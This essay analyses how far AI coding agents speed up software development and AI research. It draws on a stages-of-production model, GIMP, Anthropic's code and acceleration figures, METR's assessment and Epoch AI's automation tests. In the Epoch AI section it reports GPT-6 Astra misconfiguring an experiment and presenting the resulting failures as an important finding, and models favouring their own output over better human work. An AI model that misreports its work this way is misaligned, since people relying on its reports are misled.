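Why should a seventeenfold increase in changed lines lead to so few extra releases? Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model of production in stages. Lines make up files, files make up commits, and so on up to releases. At each stage somebody has to combine what comes from the stage below with further effort, such as checking, coordinating and deciding on the design. The output of stage s is

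y_s = [α · y_(s−1)^ρ + (1 − α) · e_s^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here y_(s−1) is the output of the stage below, e_s is the effort put into the current stage, and α sets their relative weights. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is very large, a project can make up for missing review with more code. If σ is close to zero, extra code is of little use without more review, just as extra bicycle frames are of little use without more wheels.

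The researchers found that σ = 0.25 fits best, with about 75% of the weight on the output from below. This makes the exponent ρ equal to −3, which is negative enough that the scarcer input dominates the result.

A simplified version shows how strong this is. As an illustration, take a single stage with equal weights:

Y = (0.5 · A^−3 + 0.5 · H^−3)^(−1/3)

A is the code that AI helps to write, H is all the other work, and both start at 1, so Y also starts at 1. If A rises to 2.8, matching the study's 180% increase in commits, A^−3 falls to about 0.046. The sum in brackets is then 0.023 + 0.5 = 0.523, and Y is about 1.24. If A grows without limit, its term disappears and Y is 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Almost tripling the code therefore raises Y by about 24%, which is nearly all the possible gain, and unlimited code would add only about two more percentage points.

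| Code (A) | Other work (H) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2.52 |
| 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 12.6 |

The ceiling of 26% exists only because H stays at 1. With unlimited code, output is 1.26 times H, so if AI can also supply the other work, output rises in proportion to that work and has no fixed ceiling. The result in the fourth row could happen without AI reviewers or designers. If programmers spend the hours they used to spend typing code on testing and design, and that doubles H, output can rise by about 150%. Demirer and colleagues hold human effort fixed to keep the model simple, and acknowledge that developers would shift their time in practice.

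The ceiling also depends heavily on the elasticity, σ. With equal weights, unlimited code raises output by at most 26% if σ is 0.25, 100% if it is 0.5, and 700% if it is 0.75. The estimate of 0.25 comes from fitting two numbers to five results, all for autocomplete in 2022. The researchers call the model highly stylised and the exercise suggestive. It is reasonable to conclude that code and the other work were hard to substitute for each other, but not that 26% is a general limit for software.

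### What this means for a feature gap

Suppose GIMP dropped its ban and its developers produced 2.8 times as much code, but the same few people still tested it on real files, decided how each tool should behave and checked every change. In the equal-weights illustration, the project would get 24% more done. The work between versions 3.0 and 3.2, which took a year, would have taken a little under ten months, and a Photoshop user might not have noticed the difference.

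Adobe would also keep improving Photoshop. Suppose, for illustration, that Adobe adds 100 improvements a year and GIMP adds 40, so the gap widens by 60. If GIMP adds 24% more, it makes about 50 improvements and the gap still widens by 50. If Adobe's programmers get the same boost, they add 124 and the gap widens by 74 a year, faster than before either side had agents. So the gap can stay open or even grow despite a large increase in code. This illustrates premise 2, because coding labour is no longer the binding constraint once H is the scarce input.

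The elasticity of 0.25, though, is a poor guide to what later agents can do. It describes substitution between two kinds of work, although the study's summary calls it the elasticity between AI and human effort. AI did one kind and people did the other because autocomplete in 2022 could only suggest code. In the production function, e_s can itself include work by AI. An agent that opens a PSD file, notices that a layer has moved, fixes the importer and tests it again adds to H as well as to A. Code and testing may be as hard to substitute for each other as before, but a shortage of people no longer limits the testing.

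In the study's model, code has to pass through five further stages before it becomes a release. With the fitted values, even an unlimited increase in lines of code alone would raise releases by at most about 9.5%. The estimated increase in releases was 10% for autocomplete, close to that limit, and 20% for interactive agents, about twice the limit. The estimate for agents is imprecise, but Demirer and colleagues also found more files, commits and pull requests than the model predicted, and they infer that these agents were already helping at later stages. If that was true in 2025, a limit calculated from autocomplete is of little use for predicting the effect of agents in December 2026.

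## AI companies' own software work

Most of the obstacles that keep coding agents out of GIMP don't exist at the companies that build the agents. Anthropic, for example, can use models that it hasn't released. It can pay for far more agent time than any volunteer project, and it has a strong motive to do so because faster research helps it stay ahead of its competitors. It also decides for itself which code to accept. Premises 3 and 4 of the GIMP argument, about payment and acceptance, therefore hold there almost by definition. If agents can turn cheap code into fast progress anywhere, they should be able to do it at a company like this.

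### What Anthropic counts

In October 2026 Anthropic told potential investors in a securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic separately estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

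The 90% figure measures who wrote the code, not who chose the tasks or whether anyone needed the code. If a team kept writing as much by hand as it always had, while Claude added nine times as much code for experiments that led nowhere, Claude's share would be 90% but the team would have gained nothing.

The 45-fold rise measures the volume of code, and it doesn't quite fit with the first figure. If engineers still wrote 10% of the code themselves, they would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024, which is hard to believe when their work increasingly consists of directing and reviewing. Either Claude's share is nearer 98%, or the two figures count code differently. Anthropic had also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. An increase from 8-fold to 45-fold in one quarter is so large that the counting method may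 also have changed.

Code volume also overstates output when models write longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the trial used models from early 2025.

The 26% figure is a closer measure of who decides what to do, but Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Claude may also be leading the easiest quarter of the work, which could account for less than a quarter of the progress.

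### METR's estimate of the pace

Anthropic wants this code to produce better models, so how fast its models improve is a better measure of the benefit. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

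METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on this version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

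METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Taken literally, 80% of a doubling means that the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

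Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the size of the speed-up and even more for its cause.

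Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI speeds up its research, although it sells coding agents and might be suspected of exaggerating their effect. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

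Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the overall pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold. In a securities filing at the start of November, Anthropic stated only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress, while Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic therefore has a motive to report a high figure, which impresses investors, and a motive to keep that figure below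 the threshold, so that it doesn't trigger the safety policy.

The doubling also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, who had already brought forward his forecast of automated AI research in April, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### From 45 times the code to twice the pace

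The 45-fold rise in code and the twofold rise in pace cover different periods, so comparing them directly is a poor way to judge how much of the code was wasted. METR's estimate of pace is for the year to October 2026, while the code figure is for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Code per contributor was about 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. If the four quarterly figures are comparable, which is doubtful, their geometric mean is about 8.5.

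Even 45 times as much code all year should not make research 45 times as fast. A rough calculation shows why:

1. Coding is only part of a researcher's work. Suppose it is half, and use the simplest standard formula, in which output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. If only the code increases, researchers' output rises by √45, or about 6.7 times.
2. Researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and this computing power matter about equally. With the computing power unchanged, they find better algorithms √6.7, or about 2.6, times as fast.
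3. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, and METR found no faster growth there. If algorithms normally supply between half and two-thirds of progress, as Cotra's figures imply, the overall pace rises 1.8 to 2.1 times.

| Assumption | Researchers' output | Progress in algorithms | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the code is useful, and coding is half the work | 6.7× | 2.6× | 1.8–2.1× |
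| Half the code is useful | 4.7× | 2.2× | 1.6–1.8× |
| All the code is useful, but coding is 30% of the work | 3.1× | 1.8× | 1.4–1.5× |

The first row matches METR's estimate partly by luck, and the calculation can't establish how useful the code was. But it does show that the amount of code could rise 45-fold while the pace of progress only doubled, without most of the code being worthless. The formula also assumes that extra code can substitute fairly easily for other work. If the elasticity were 0.25, the value Demirer and colleagues fitted to autocomplete, the same rise in code would speed up progress by less than 10% with other work unchanged. If METR is right about the cause of the doubling, either that elasticity is too low for agents or Claude is helping with much more than code.

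Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculates in the other direction, from the pace of progress to the labour it requires. Doubling the overall pace requires finding better algorithms two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more labour each month. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must by now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

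Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI makes them about twelve times faster. This is weak evidence, because developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by nearly 40 percentage points. Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on its starting figure. If the overall pace had risen to 1.4 times its earlier level instead of doubling, the same calculation would give only about 2.6 to 3.2 times as much labour, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find.

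### Why companies did not simply hire more engineers

Around the start of 2025, when the best public models could handle hour-long coding tasks, two people argued online about whether engineering labour limits AI research. The first thought companies were instead short of computing power and good judgement about what to try. In this view, tricks that work in small models often fail in large ones, so a company learns most from big experiments, but its chips are already busy all day. If engineering labour were the limit, such rich companies would already have hired enough engineers to remove it. AI engineers might therefore double the pace of research at most, but wouldn't multiply it by ten.

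The second speaker replied that AI could supply a kind of engineer that a company can't hire, one who works ten times as fast, around the clock, for very little money, and who can be trained once and run as many copies. Fifty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each busy a quarter of the time, would have cost about $400,000 a year, comparable to a salary at an AI company. The speaker also thought that fast, competent engineering mattered at least as much as research taste. But this claim was about labour, and making researchers ten times as productive would not necessarily make research ten times as fast, because computing power might still limit it.

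Hiring more researchers and speeding up the work differ most clearly when each experiment depends on the one before. Suppose an experiment takes two days to write, three to run and one to analyse. A researcher working every day can finish about 61 a year. Nine new colleagues can start other experiments, if there are enough chips, but they can't do much to shorten this sequence. An agent that writes and analyses ten times as fast cuts each experiment from 6 days to 3.3, which allows about 111 a year. Even an infinitely fast agent could not get past 122 unless it also shortened the three-day run. Agents may well do that, since making experiments use less computing power is engineering work.

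METR's result counts against the strong form of the hiring argument. Progress has roughly doubled, AI is probably the main reason, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people. But a doubling is also the most the first speaker would allow. The disagreement now is whether the pace will keep rising. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

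#### The same inference as with GIMP

The first speaker argued that AI companies would have hired enough engineers to end any shortage, so there must be no shortage. This is the same kind of inference as the one about GIMP, applied to AI research. Both depend on rejecting one premise and assuming the others, and the hiring argument assumes that new employees and agents are the same kind of labour. The second speaker disputed that assumption, much as a defender of the agents points to GIMP's maintainers or its lack of users.

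However, the two arguments differ over premise 2. Coding labour must be the binding constraint for the GIMP argument to hold, but under the hiring argument it is not. Someone can accept both, because GIMP and Anthropic are very different organisations. But if cheap engineers would make little difference even at an AI company, a gap in a volunteer project is weak evidence about agents.

The hiring argument is also much stronger for an AI company than for GIMP. A rich company can hire people for the work it needs, so a job it leaves unfilled may well be unnecessary. GIMP was short of programmers for years while it had plenty for them to do. GIMP should also be easier to speed up in one respect, because trying a new filter takes seconds on an ordinary computer, while testing an idea for a large model can occupy thousands of chips. If GIMP's developers wanted agents and knew what to ask for,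 computing power for experiments would hardly limit them.

### Work without an automatic check

METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and its link to broader abilities is uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

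Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, which is less well specified. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. It graded the results against the requirements it would set for an employee, and a score of 100% meant that it could safely hand the task over. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

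The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. When asked to run a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A coding test would not have caught this, because the program ran correctly. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still made a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. An agent redesigning GIMP's menus could easily make a similar mistake.

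In Hong's November test, newer models also fell short of the employee standard on every task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models were as good as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's 26%, because the company used its own models to judge how much of the work Claude had led.

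No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Models will always look unsuccessful on a set of tasks if the solved ones are removed. A list of Photoshop features that GIMP lacks has the same problem, because each feature leaves the list once GIMP gets it.

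In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they think how fast AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

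Epoch AI's results support the first part of this view, since two models with nearly equal benchmark scores were 17 points apart on ordinary office work. But the best average on open-ended work rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, although the two rounds may not be exactly comparable.

The claim about organisations fits GIMP, which bans AI-written code, better than it fits Anthropic. Anthropic's engineers already direct and review Claude's work instead of writing most of the code, so the company has made much of the change that other organisations still face. It is now more likely to be limited by computing power for experiments and by the models' judgement.
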